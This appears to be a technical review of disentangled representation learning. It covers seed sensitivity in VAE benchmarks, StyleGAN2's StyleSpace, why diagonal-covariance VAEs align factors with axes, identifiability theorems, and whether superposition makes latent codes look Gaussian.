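The figures behind these averages differ widely between datasets. The table shows the percentage breakdown of the variance in MIG for five datasets. Noisy-dSprites places the shapes on a background of random noise, Cars3D contains images of cars, and SmallNORB contains photographs of toys.

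| Dataset | Objective | Regularisation strength | Seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 26 | 46 | 28 |
| 3D Shapes | 20 | 39 | 41 |
| Cars3D | 34 | 25 | 41 |
| Noisy-dSprites | 11 | 18 | 71 |
| SmallNORB | 71 | 17 | 12 |

The objective mattered most on SmallNORB and on Scream-dSprites, whose backgrounds are patches of Munch's The Scream. One of the six methods performed poorly on Scream-dSprites, which probably raises the share of variance explained by the objective there. On the other five datasets, averaged over all six metrics, the objective explained 26 per cent of the variance and the seed explained about half.

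The methods mostly succeeded in making the coordinates of the sampled codes uncorrelated, as they were designed to do. But researchers usually use the encoder's mean μ, without the added noise, as the representation. The coordinates of μ generally became more correlated as regularisation increased, except in one method that penalises this correlation directly. Noise can hide such a correlation in the sampled codes. Suppose the first coordinate's mean varies with a standard deviation of 1 and has almost no noise added, while the second coordinate's mean is always a tenth of the first's and its noise has a standard deviation of 1. The means then have a correlation of 1, but the sampled coordinates have a correlation of only about 0.1.

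The wide range of scores matters more because good models are hard to pick out without labels. Locatello and colleagues compared disentanglement scores with quantities that need no labels, such as reconstruction error and the KL term, and found no clear pattern. They also chose the best regularisation setting on one dataset and tested it on another. When the metric stayed the same, the chosen setting matched or beat a randomly selected model 59 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Even on the original dataset, with only the seed changed, the figure was 81 per cent.

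Locatello and colleagues also tested a common argument for disentanglement, that it lets later systems learn from fewer examples. They trained classifiers to predict the factors from the codes, and divided their accuracy with 100 training examples by their accuracy with 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have a higher ratio. The main comparison used decision trees, which split the data on one coordinate at a time and so should benefit from having each factor on its own coordinate. This makes the negative result more surprising than it would be for linear classifiers, since rotating the codes makes little difference to them.

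On dSprites and its variants, higher scores on most metrics were correlated with more accurate classifiers. This may be because some metrics also give higher scores to codes that contain more information. Few of the models were well disentangled, so the experiment provides little evidence about how useful a fully disentangled code would be.

The study covers one convolutional architecture, a fixed code length and mostly synthetic images, so a different architecture might do better. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) extended it to more than 14,000 models and an eighth dataset, and reached the same main conclusions. There is also a smaller replication problem consistent with these conclusions. Kim and Mnih had reported a perfect disentanglement score for FactorVAE on 3D Shapes, but *Variance Constrained Autoencoding*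 (2020) got a lower one.

### The same scores on GANs

The three DCI scores reported earlier for StyleGAN2's Z and W spaces came from a comparison that also included a third space, which Wu and colleagues call StyleSpace, or S. Its coordinates are the "style" numbers that each generator layer computes by applying an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) to w. Each number scales one channel, or feature map, in that layer. For faces of 1024 by 1024 pixels, S has 9,088 dimensions and W has 512.

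| Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| S | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

W and S differ mostly in how well attributes line up with the coordinates. Since s = Bw + c, any linear read-out from S is also a linear read-out from W: a·s = (Bᵀa)·w + a·c. W must therefore be at least as linearly decodable as S, yet it scores 0.21 lower for disentanglement and 0.30 lower for completeness. The same thing happens in the rotated-square example, although in this trained network the matrix B can also stretch the space.

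The same relation doesn't hold for steering. An edit in S can change one channel and leave the other 9,087 alone. Usually no step in W can do the same, because W has only 512 dimensions and a step in it normally changes many channels at once.

S also has many more coordinates, so some could match an attribute by chance. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because S also outscored a w code of similar length. In this second comparison, Wu and colleagues generated new images by giving each of the generator's 18 layers a different random w, which produces a code of 9,216 numbers, slightly more than S has. On these images, the w code scored 0.54 for disentanglement and 0.64 for completeness, while S scored 0.63 and 0.81.

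Wu and colleagues calculated which pixels respond to each StyleGAN2 channel and compared these areas with an automatic outline of the hair, mouth and other parts of the face. Across 1,000 images, 1,871 of the 6,048 channels that act on feature maps consistently affected one part. The ear had separate channels for its visibility, its shape and the presence of an earring. For each part, between four and ten of the ten most localised channels changed something that Wu and colleagues judged meaningful. StyleGAN2 had no disentanglement objective, so a generator can have useful axes without one, though these axes are in a hidden layer rather than in the code that one samples.

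Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangled Representations from Non-Disentangled Models*, asked whether a change of coordinates could turn W into a disentangled code. They trained ordinary StyleGAN2 models on the synthetic datasets and, without using labels, found ten perpendicular directions in W. They described each w by its coordinates along these directions. To score real images, they trained an encoder on 500,000 generated images to predict the ten coordinates.

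They took the directions from GANSpace, SeFa, Voynov and Babenko's method, and a new method that finds the directions with the largest effect on a deeper layer at one fixed code. The table gives the mean MIG. MPI3D has seven factors and Isaac3D has nine.

| Directions from | Cars3D | 3D Shapes | MPI3D | Isaac3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANSpace | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| SeFa | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
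| Deeper-layer method | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Voynov and Babenko | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

By this measure, ordinary GANs do about as well as VAEs trained for disentanglement. On Cars3D, GANSpace had a higher average score than any VAE method in Locatello and colleagues' study, and the GAN scores tended to vary less between seeds. On Isaac3D, SeFa also beat two versions of InfoStyleGAN (a StyleGAN with InfoGAN's extra term), which scored 0.33 and 0.40. For the other datasets, Khrulkov and colleagues had to read the VAE scores off published plots, so those comparisons are approximate.

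They conclude that StyleGAN's latent space is already disentangled to a high degree, but their scores, mostly below 0.25 out of 1, only weakly support this. The scores also depend on the quality of the directions and the encoder. On 3D Shapes, the same eight generators scored 0.16 with one set of directions and 0.40 with another, so a low score can mean the search missed good directions. The encoder adds its own errors, and cyclic factors such as hue lower MIG even when the code for them is orderly.

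### Have newer methods changed the picture?

The best scores have risen a lot. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) reports a DCI disentanglement of 0.71 on MPI3D's simplest images, compared with 0.30 for the best VAE it tested and 0.32 for SeFa. On the FactorVAE score, its method reached 0.93, compared with 0.41 and 0.52 respectively. For batches of images that share the value of one factor, this score measures how well the index of the coordinate that varies least predicts which factor is shared. The improvement over other recent diffusion-based methods was smaller. The gains came from a different family of generative models and an added mechanism that aligns representations with factors, which is the kind of bias the theorem shows is necessary.

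Sensitivity to the seed has also fallen in some methods. The flow model in *From Core to Detail* matched the best VAE's MIG on dSprites with a tenth of the variation between seeds. On 3D Shapes, its FactorVAE score was 0.80 ± 0.01, while β-VAE's was 0.83 ± 0.15. Choosing the model's regularisation strength, λ, is still difficult. Setting λ to 0.1 worked well on dSprites, where a value of 1 gave a weak and unstable MIG of 0.14 ± 0.10. But on 3D Shapes, λ = 1 gave the highest DCI disentanglement of any model. Someone without labels would not know which value to choose, the same problem Locatello and colleagues described.

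Methods still differ widely in how well they separate factors. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025) tested six methods on sequences of images, which contain information about time that single images lack. On 3D Shapes, DCI scores for how well each coordinate keeps to a single factor ranged from 0.23 to 0.92. One method scored 0.54 on this measure but 0.92 on a measure of how well the code predicts the factors, so its code contained much of the information about the factors but didn't divide it neatly among the coordinates.

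Measurement can also mislead when there are few images. *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology* retested a β-VAE on small parts of dSprites in which only two factors varied. The part that varies only size and shape has just 18 images, so even random variation in a coordinate can appear to identify the size. Coordinates that were inactive on the full dataset reached a normalised mutual information of up to 0.96 with size, compared with at most 0.20 across all the images.

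*Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (2025) also follows the advice to state the bias openly. It assumes that the density of the data jumps sharply at particular values of individual factors. In the space of the true factors, these jumps form flat walls at right angles to the axes, so a method can look for coordinates that give the walls this orientation. In theory, this recovers only the interval between two jumps in which a factor lies, not its exact value. The method was still useful on 3D Shapes, even though the jumps there are not pronounced.

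## Why do VAEs align factors with axes at all?

Ordinary VAEs and β-VAEs often encode a factor in a single coordinate, although the Gaussian prior has no preferred axes and no term in the objective explicitly rewards this alignment. By the impossibility theorem, a method can disentangle factors only if it is biased towards particular codes, so a VAE's bias must have another source.

Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced the alignment to a shortcut in the encoder. They first proved that the prior can't cause it. Rotating the codes and having the decoder undo the rotation, as in the proof of the impossibility theorem, changes neither the log-likelihood nor the lower bound that VAEs maximise.

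For the lower bound, this proof assumes that the encoder can rotate its noise along with the codes, but in practice it can't. For each image, the encoder outputs one standard deviation per coordinate and no correlations, so the cloud of codes has a diagonal covariance matrix. Suppose the standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.5. After a 45-degree rotation, both coordinates have a variance of 0.13, and their correlation is 0.92 in magnitude. A diagonal encoder has to replace this tilted cloud with another shape, which can change the objective's value. Rolínek and colleagues assume that researchers adopted diagonal covariance for computational convenience, hence the "by accident" in their title.

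### A linear decoder with two coordinates

Suppose the decoder turns a code into the image z₁c₁ + z₂c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are vectors of pixel values. The encoder adds independent noise ε₁ and ε₂, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. The average squared error that this noise causes in the image is

E‖ε₁c₁ + ε₂c₂‖² = σ₁²‖c₁‖² + σ₂²‖c₂‖²

The term containing c₁·c₂ vanishes because the two noises are uncorrelated. Less noise would reduce the error, but the KL term penalises small standard deviations. When both are well below 1, the part of the penalty that depends on them is close to −log(σ₁σ₂), apart from a constant. Holding the penalty fixed therefore means holding the product σ₁σ₂ at some value κ. Since a² + b² is never less than 2ab, the smallest possible error is

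2κ‖c₁‖‖c₂‖

The encoder reaches it when σ₁‖c₁‖ = σ₂‖c₂‖, which gives the coordinate with the larger effect on the image less noise.

Rotating the code changes c₁ and c₂ but not the area of the parallelogram they span. That area is ‖c₁‖‖c₂‖ sin α, where α is the angle between c₁ and c₂, so the product of their lengths is smallest when sin α is largest, at 90 degrees. The objective therefore favours codes whose coordinates change the image in perpendicular directions.

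Rolínek and colleagues give an example with c₁ = (4, −3, 5) and c₂ = (1, 1, −1), whose squared lengths are 50 and 3. The smallest error is 24.5κ. Rotating the code by 45 degrees changes the squared lengths to 30.5 and 22.5 and more than doubles the error, to 52.4κ. The original vectors are 109 degrees apart, so a rotation of about 5 degrees in the right direction would make them perpendicular and reduce the error slightly, to 23.2κ.

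This preference disappears if c₁ and c₂ are perpendicular and equally long, because they then stay perpendicular after any rotation. Rolínek and colleagues tested this by training linear β-VAEs on points from a rectangle embedded in three dimensions, with its two sides as the factors. When the sides were equally long, different training runs produced codes rotated by arbitrary angles, and the average disentanglement score was 0.51 out of 1. Making one side 1.2 times as long raised the score to 0.76, and a ratio of 1.5 raised it to 0.98. The two factors were independent in all three cases, so the difference in variance, rather than independence alone, determined the axes.

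### When the decoder is nonlinear

In a real decoder, the effect of changing z_j depends on the current code. Column j of the decoder's Jacobian J, the matrix of first derivatives at one code, lists how fast each pixel changes as z_j increases. Adding small noise ε to that code changes the image by approximately Jε, so the columns of J take the place of c₁ and c₂.

Rolínek and colleagues proved that with a fixed total KL penalty, the noise causes the least error when the columns of J are orthogonal at every training image. The proof relies on this linear approximation. It also assumes that the decoder ignores some coordinates, which contain almost pure noise, and that the encoder gives the others precise values. In their experiments, the simplified KL term that follows from this assumption stayed within 3 per cent of the true one for at least 90 per cent of training. The proof also sums the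 logarithms of the images' errors rather than the errors themselves, and allows a different rotation for each image, which may not be possible with a network's shared weights.

The white square from earlier sections helps explain why perpendicular changes might match factors. Let L be the length of its side in pixels. Moving it right by a small distance δ brightens the L pixels along its right edge by δ and darkens those along its left edge by δ. Enlarging it by δ brightens the pixels along all four edges by δ/2. In the dot product of these two changes, the contributions from the left and right edges cancel, so the columns for position and size are perpendicular. Their squared lengths are 2L for position and L for size.

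If position and size vary equally widely, a 45-degree rotation increases the noise error by only 6 per cent. If position varies four times as widely as size, the squared lengths become 32L and L, and the same rotation nearly triples the error. The pressure towards the axes therefore depends on how widely each factor varies, even in the same kind of picture.

Rolínek and colleagues also trained a β-VAE whose encoder could output any covariance matrix, to test whether the diagonal covariance is responsible. The table's disentanglement score is a variant of MIG that uses prediction accuracy. The distance from orthogonality is zero when the columns of J are perpendicular and differ in length.

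| Model | dSprites, disentanglement | dSprites, distance from orthogonality | MNIST, distance from orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, diagonal covariance | 0.33 | 0.76 | – |
| VAE, diagonal covariance | 0.21 | 1.08 | 1.59 |
| β-VAE, full covariance | 0.12 | 1.73 | 1.93 |
| Autoencoder without noise | 0.09 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Random decoder | – | 1.86 | 2.11 |

With a full covariance matrix, the β-VAE did little better than an autoencoder without noise. This is good evidence for the mechanism, since the two β-VAEs differ only in the covariance. Among repeated runs of the same β-VAE on dSprites, those with more nearly orthogonal columns had higher disentanglement scores. But the effect is weaker on MNIST, where the VAE's decoder is closer to a random decoder than to an orthogonal one.

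### Does orthogonality separate independent factors?

Allen starts from a probabilistic definition of disentanglement. When one coordinate of the code changes and the others stay fixed, the generated images trace out a curve. Position along the curve measures how far the image has changed. A model is disentangled if positions along the curves for different coordinates are independent, and the density of its images is a product of one-dimensional densities, one for each curve.

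For independent latent coordinates, the density of a generated image g(z) is

p(g(z)) = Πᵢ p(zᵢ) / sᵢ(z)

The numbers sᵢ are the singular values of the Jacobian, which measure how much the decoder stretches the latent space in different directions. Allen proves that a continuous, one-to-one and almost everywhere differentiable decoder is disentangled exactly when it meets two conditions at almost every code:

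- The columns of J are orthogonal, so that each sᵢ is the length of column i.
- Each sᵢ depends only on zᵢ, so changing one coordinate doesn't alter how strongly the others affect the image.

The second condition is hard to meet. The white square violates it even when position and size each have their own coordinate, because a larger square changes more pixels when it moves. The squared length of the position column is 2L, so the effect of the position coordinate depends on size. This code would fail Allen's definition despite having a perfect MIG.

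Allen also proves that the true generator and the learned decoder have the same factors, except for their order and sign, if both meet the conditions and produce the same density. The curvature of the log-density must also differ between directions at almost every image. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because these conditions exclude most generators.

The recovered factors may not be the ones a person had in mind. For a linear generator, they are the principal components of the images. Suppose two independent factors change the image equally strongly, in directions 60 degrees apart. The principal components are then the sum and difference of those directions, so each coordinate mixes both factors equally. Allen doesn't count this as a failure, because nothing in the distribution of images identifies the original pair. But someone who wanted age on one coordinate and face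 width on another would get two mixtures of them.

The argument that VAEs satisfy the conditions begins with an exact identity. If the encoder can choose any Gaussian cloud, the best covariance Σₓ for an image x satisfies

Σₓ⁻¹ = I + (1/βσ²) E[JᵀJ − (x − g(z))ᵀH]

Here σ² is the noise variance the decoder assumes for each pixel, H contains the decoder's second derivatives, and E averages over codes in the cloud. The off-diagonal entries of JᵀJ are the dot products between different columns of J. A diagonal encoder can satisfy the identity only if the right-hand side is also diagonal, which pushes the columns of J toward being orthogonal.

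This argument is approximate in three places. The identity constrains only an average over each cloud, not each code. Its two terms could also have off-diagonal entries that cancel, so Allen assumes each term is diagonal by itself. Even then, the second condition follows only to first order, for codes close to those of real images. Allen suggests these gaps may explain why disentanglement varies so much between training runs.

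In the same account, raising β acts like assuming a larger noise variance, βσ². This widens the encoder's clouds and makes them overlap more, so the pressure on the decoder covers more of the latent space, but reconstructions become blurrier. In Allen's experiments on dSprites, MIG and the diagonality of the derivative terms broadly rose with β when the encoder's covariance was diagonal, but showed no clear trend when it was full. Lowering β from 1 to 0.001 during training gave both sharp images and good disentanglement. A standard GAN has no encoder clouds, so its training lacks this pressure.

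### What can be recovered under other assumptions?

Additional data can also rule out rotations. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) adds an observed variable u to each example, such as a class label or a time index. The latent coordinates must be independent once u is known, and their distributions must depend on u.

For example, suppose two latent coordinates each have a variance of 1 in class A, but have variances of 4 and 1 in class B. Rotating the code by 45 degrees leaves the Gaussian for class A unchanged. In class B, the rotation gives both coordinates a variance of 2.5 and a correlation of 0.6 in magnitude. A model that requires independent coordinates within each class therefore can't use the rotated code.

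Khemakhem and colleagues prove that, in general, the latents can be recovered up to a function of each coordinate, followed by a linear map that mixes the results. If more than the latents' mean changes with u, the linear map often only reorders the coordinates. Each factor then has its own axis, but possibly on a nonlinear scale, so the theorem can guarantee alignment with axes without guaranteeing that the factors can be decoded linearly.

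The reverse is possible even without observing u. *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the prior is a mixture of any number of Gaussians and that the decoder is piecewise affine (affine within each region of the latent space), as ReLU networks are. If the decoder is also continuous and maps different codes to different images, any two such models with the same distribution of images have codes related by an invertible affine map, z′ = Az + b. If the prior is a single standard Gaussian, this map can only be a rotation or reflection.

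Restricting the decoder to piecewise affine functions rules out the twist from the previous section that turned straight directions into spirals, because the decoder would need curved operations to undo it.

An invertible affine map z′ = Az + b preserves linear decodability because a weighted sum of the old coordinates can be rewritten as a weighted sum of the new ones plus a constant. Under Yao and colleagues' rule for changing coordinates, read-out weights w become A⁻ᵀw, and the shift b changes only the constant. A steering direction v becomes Av, and directions whose effects add in one model still do so in the other. But each coordinate of z′ is a weighted sum of all the coordinates of z, so factors keep their own axes only if A just reorders and rescales the coordinates. Angles also change unless A is a rotation, reflection or uniform rescaling, so two attributes can have perpendicular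 directions in one model but not in the other.

If the models the theorem covers fit the data perfectly, the same attributes must be linear in all of them, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that attributes have straight directions. This result may be one reason Asperti and Tonelli could map codes linearly between separately trained VAEs.

Kivva and colleagues can also recover the axes, up to order, scale and shift, if the coordinates are independent within each Gaussian of the mixture and, for some pair of Gaussians, the ratio of variances is different for every coordinate. The two classes above meet the variance condition, with ratios of 4 and 1, and the examples don't need labels.

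The guarantees apply to models that reproduce the data distribution exactly. Real training uses finite data and may not find the best fit, and a VAE maximises only a bound on the likelihood. If several codes can produce the same image, the theorem may also allow a different affine map in each region of the latent space, so a straight line in one model's latent space could be bent in another's. When Kivva and colleagues trained a VAE with a mixture prior on MNIST ten times, the codes from different runs were similar but not identical, with an average correlation of about 0.7 on a strict measure and 0.91 to 0.94 on a looser one.

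### When the largest changes are not the factors

If variance determines a VAE's axes, they will match human-interpretable factors only when the variance in the dataset happens to align with those factors. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, tested this by changing the images slightly while keeping their factors the same. They had also proved that under a simplified version of the objective, a linear VAE has the same axes as PCA on the whole dataset. A nonlinear VAE's axes depend on local variance instead, because its noise reaches only nearby codes. Small changes to the images can therefore change these axes without changing the main differences between images.

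Zietlow and colleagues trained several β-VAEs on a dataset and kept the most and the least disentangled. They then trained another network to compute a faint pattern from each image's factors and add it to the image. The pattern made images easier to reconstruct from the least disentangled model's code and harder to reconstruct from the most disentangled model's. They trained new models on the altered images and, as a control, on images with added random noise of the same maximum size. The table gives the average MIG over ten runs.

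| Model | dSprites, original | Altered | Noise | 3D Shapes, original | Altered | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

β-TCVAE is another VAE that encourages independent coordinates. SlowVAE and PCL (permutation contrastive learning) both use the order of images in time, but PCL is not a VAE.

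On 3D Shapes, the altered images reduced β-VAE's score from 0.60 to 0.09, close to the 0.06 of an autoencoder with no preferred axes, while random noise did no harm. PCL's score hardly changed, so the factors were still recoverable. The dSprites results are less convincing than those for 3D Shapes because random noise alone also lowered the VAEs' scores, and it lowered FactorVAE's more than the designed pattern did.

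SlowVAE's drop on 3D Shapes is the most surprising, because the factors are provably recoverable under its prior. In practice, it still seems to have relied on the same chance pattern of variance in the data as the other models. Retuning the regularisation helped only when it was strong enough that models began to leave necessary coordinates unused, and Zietlow and colleagues excluded those runs.

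We can't tell from the drop in MIG whether the factors stopped being linearly decodable, because training on the altered datasets may have done little more than rotate the codes.

Zietlow and colleagues designed the patterns to make these models fail, so the experiment doesn't establish how often they would fail on ordinary data. The paper leaves open whether real data reliably has the local structure that helped on the original datasets. There is some reason to doubt this for faces, since GANSpace's second-largest component in StyleGAN2 turned the head and changed apparent gender together.

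## Would superposition make activations look Gaussian?

The explanations of disentanglement so far assume that a few factors produce the images and that the code has room for all of them. Elhage and colleagues questioned this assumption. It suits factors like an object's orientation, but images might also depend on a huge number of features that are each rare and unimportant, yet matter a lot together. Superposition would be the natural way to represent these features. Since overlapping features can't each have their own axis, superposition might be a major reason why disentanglement is difficult.

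Superposition can't explain the mostly poor disentanglement scores of Locatello and colleagues' models on benchmarks such as dSprites, because the models had more coordinates than there were factors. The factors also aren't sparse, since every shape has a position and a size. A rotation of the code is enough to explain these failures. Superposition is a more plausible obstacle for photographs, which contain far more kinds of rare detail than a code has coordinates.

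In footnote 22 of the same paper, Elhage and colleagues note that GANs and VAEs often assume a Gaussian latent space, while sparse variables are "very non-Gaussian". But by the central limit theorem, a sum of many sparse variables looks more Gaussian. They conclude that the latent spaces of some generative models "may in fact force models to use superposition".

The central limit theorem supports the claim that superposition makes activations look Gaussian. The conclusion depends on a separate claim, the converse, that a Gaussian prior implies superposition.

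### How quickly do sums of sparse features become Gaussian?

Excess kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are compared with a Gaussian's. For a variable x with mean zero, it is E[x⁴]/E[x²]² − 3, which equals zero for a Gaussian.

Suppose a feature is absent, with value zero, with probability 1 − p, and otherwise has a strength drawn from N(0, 1). Then E[x²] = p and E[x⁴] = 3p, so its excess kurtosis is

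3p/p² − 3 = 3(1 − p)/p

For independent variables with mean zero, the quantity E[x⁴] − 3E[x²]², called the fourth cumulant, adds up in the same way as the variance. The sum of n such features therefore has a fourth cumulant of 3np(1 − p) and a variance of np. Dividing the first by the square of the second gives the excess kurtosis of the sum:

3(1 − p)/(pn)

On average, pn features are active at once, so for sparse features the excess kurtosis is about 3 divided by that number. If each feature is active 1 per cent of the time, the excess kurtosis is 297 for one feature, 3.0 for a sum of 100 and 0.03 for a sum of 10,000.

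The exact figures depend on how strong a feature is when present. In Elhage and colleagues' toy models, active features have strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives 175 instead of 297 for a single feature.

Unequal contributions slow the convergence much more. The excess kurtosis of a sum is Σ sᵢ²κᵢ, where κᵢ is the excess kurtosis of feature i and sᵢ is its share of the total variance. If the shares of 10,000 features are proportional to 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, the sum has an excess kurtosis of 5.1, compared with 0.03 for equal shares, because the few largest features dominate.

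### Does a Gaussian shape reveal superposition?

Features can also mix without superposition. Suppose 512 sparse features have perpendicular directions in a 512-dimensional space, but a rotation spreads each one over all the coordinates. If every entry of the rotation matrix has the same size, each coordinate is a sum of all 512 features with equal weights, apart from signs, and its excess kurtosis is 297/512 = 0.58. A random rotation has entries of unequal size and gives about 1.73 on average. In both cases the coordinates are far closer to Gaussian than the features, which each have an excess kurtosis of 297.

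Elhage and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that every neuron can help represent every input without any superposition. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition by overlap between feature directions and a decoder's ability to recover the features. Neurons that respond to several features do not by themselves establish superposition, since a rotation can produce them.

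The table compares codes with and without superposition. Each code has 512 dimensions, and the last column gives the average excess kurtosis along a random direction.

| Features | Chance that each is present | Active at once | Superposition | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 50% | 256 | No | 0.02 |
| 512 | 1% | 5 | No | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | Yes | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | Yes | 9.0 |

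The code closest to a Gaussian has no superposition, while the code furthest from a Gaussian has superposition. Excess kurtosis depends mostly on how many features are active at once, which is different from the number of features per dimension.

Activations look less Gaussian along feature directions than along random ones. In the third code, a feature's own direction picks up interference from the other 9,999 features. If the directions are random and have length 1, each of the other features contributes on average 1/512 of its variance, so together they contribute 19.5 times as much variance as the feature itself. The feature therefore accounts for 4.9 per cent of the variance along its direction, and the excess kurtosis there is about 0.79, nearly nine times that along a random direction. In the second code, which has no overlap, the excess kurtosis along a feature's direction would be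 297.

If we knew how sparse the features were, we could use this difference to estimate how much they overlap. But their sparsity is usually unknown, and a direction with low kurtosis may simply belong to a dense feature. Elhage and colleagues list a statistical test for superposition among their open questions, and a histogram of each coordinate can't serve as that test.

Small values of excess kurtosis are also hard to measure. For nearly Gaussian data, an estimate from N independent samples has a standard error of about √(24/N), so it takes about 12,000 samples for a value of 0.09 to be two standard errors above zero. Even a value of exactly zero wouldn't prove that the distribution is Gaussian. A feature that is 0 two thirds of the time and otherwise +1 or −1 with equal probability has zero excess kurtosis, although it takes only three values.

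### Why Gaussian coordinates don't make a Gaussian code

A code follows the prior N(0, I) only if its coordinates are jointly Gaussian, which is a stronger condition than each one looking Gaussian by itself. Rotating sparse features changes the histogram of each coordinate but not the norm of any code, so the norms still differ from those of a Gaussian code. For a Gaussian code of 512 numbers, the standard deviation of the squared norm is only 6 per cent of its mean. For the 512 rotated sparse features, it is 76 per cent, because some inputs have many more active features than others. About 0.6 per cent of inputs have no active features, so their code is exactly zero.

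Superposition brings the norms closer to those of a Gaussian. With 10,000 features, 100 of them active at once, the standard deviation of the squared norm falls to 18 per cent of its mean, which is still three times the Gaussian figure. A larger discrepancy is that every code lies in one of a huge number of 100-dimensional subspaces, because its 100 active directions span only 100 of the 512 dimensions. A Gaussian code would almost never lie in any of these subspaces.

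The theory usually assumes this regime. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), for example, assumes far fewer active features than neurons and far more features in total. The sparsity also makes it possible to recover the features. Elhage and colleagues cite a compressed sensing result that recovering k active features out of n takes at least on the order of k log(n/k) dimensions. For k = 100 and n = 10,000, that is 460, ignoring the constant, which is just within the available 512. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map needs a width nearly proportional to k², or about 10,000 here, to read back every combination of k features. The features may therefore be recoverable by a method that exploits their sparsity, but not by one dot product per feature.

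Adding active features makes the code more Gaussian but harder to decode. If the code became exactly Gaussian, it would have the same distribution after any rotation, so no statistical analysis of the codes could identify a feature's direction without also using the images.

### Can an exactly Gaussian prior force superposition?

A GAN's input codes are exactly Gaussian, so the relevant result is Cramér's theorem rather than the central limit theorem: if the sum of two independent variables is Gaussian, then both variables are Gaussian (Bobkov, Chistyakov and Götze, 2015, *Regularized Distributions and Entropic Stability of Cramer's Characterization of the Normal Law*).

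The theorem extends to longer sums by treating one term as the first variable and all the rest as the second. Suppose a GAN's code were a sum of independent features, each multiplied by a fixed direction. Along any direction u, the code would be

u·z = Σ (u·Wᵢ) xᵢ

where Wᵢ is the direction of feature i and xᵢ its strength. This projection is exactly Gaussian, so every feature that contributes to it must be Gaussian too. A feature that is exactly zero 99 per cent of the time isn't, so it can't be one of the terms, however many others there are. In this strict sense, a GAN's prior rules out superposition of independent sparse features instead of forcing it.

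Features that depend on each other can escape the theorem. Take a one-number code z, and let max(z, 0) be the strength of a smile and max(−z, 0) the strength of a frown. Then

z = (+1) · max(z, 0) + (−1) · max(−z, 0)

Suppose z is exactly Gaussian, with positive values encoding a smile and negative values encoding a frown. The two features share one dimension, each is absent half the time, and a ReLU recovers both without error. Elhage and colleagues' toy models learned opposite pairs like this, although the features in those models were independent, so both members of a pair could sometimes be active. We could equally describe smile and frown as one feature with two signs, in which case there is no superposition, and the Gaussian prior is consistent with either description.

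A generator can also make sparse features from Gaussian codes that don't store them as terms of a sum. It can compute ReLU(n·z − 2.33), which is positive for 1 per cent of codes, and turn the result into a hat or a tattoo. With 512 perpendicular directions n, it gets 512 independent sparse features. The generator's hidden activations can then represent these features linearly, and those activations don't have to be Gaussian like the prior.

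With 10,000 random directions, the generator can produce 10,000 such features from the same 512 numbers, but the directions overlap slightly. Two directions with a cosine of 0.044, a typical value in 512 dimensions, give features that occur together about a third more often than if they were independent. The directions must overlap because there are more features than dimensions, and the same would be true with a uniform prior. Neither case is superposition in Elhage and colleagues' sense, because the code is not a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength.

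### What survives for a VAE

A VAE's aggregate posterior only approximates the prior, so Cramér's theorem doesn't directly rule out sparse features. The theorem has approximate versions, but they are too weak to rule them out in practice.

One of them, which Bobkov and colleagues trace to Sapogov and later refinements, measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Suppose a sum with standard deviation 1 is within ε of a Gaussian, and one of its terms has standard deviation v. Then that term is within

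C / (v√log(1/ε))

of a Gaussian, where C is a constant, apart from another factor that is never below 1. For one of 10,000 equal features, v is 0.01. Even if C were 1, this bound would be informative only for ε below e^(−10,000), since no gap can exceed 1. A sum can therefore be as close to Gaussian as any experiment could measure without telling us anything about its individual features.

For KL divergence, which the VAE objective uses, there is no general bound. Bobkov and colleagues cite a construction of two independent variables with equal variances whose sum is arbitrarily close to Gaussian, while each variable stays at least a fixed distance from every Gaussian. The construction needs only two variables, so the result doesn't depend on adding up thousands of features.

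A VAE's encoder adds Gaussian noise to its codes, which restores some of the constraint. The noise can be split into independent Gaussian parts, one for each term, so a noisy sum is also a sum of noisy terms. Bobkov, Chistyakov and Götze (2015), in *Stability of Cramer's Characterization of Normal Laws in Information Distances*, write D for the KL divergence from the Gaussian with the same mean and variance. If each of two terms has added noise with standard deviation σ, and their noisy sum has a small enough divergence D_σ, then for each noisy term

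D ≤ c / (σ⁶ log(1/D_σ))

where c is a constant. Halving this bound requires squaring D_σ, for example reducing it from 0.001 to 0.000001. If σ is 0.1, the factor 1/σ⁶ is also a million. The three mathematicians prove that the logarithmic dependence is essentially the best possible, so a sharper proof wouldn't change this much.

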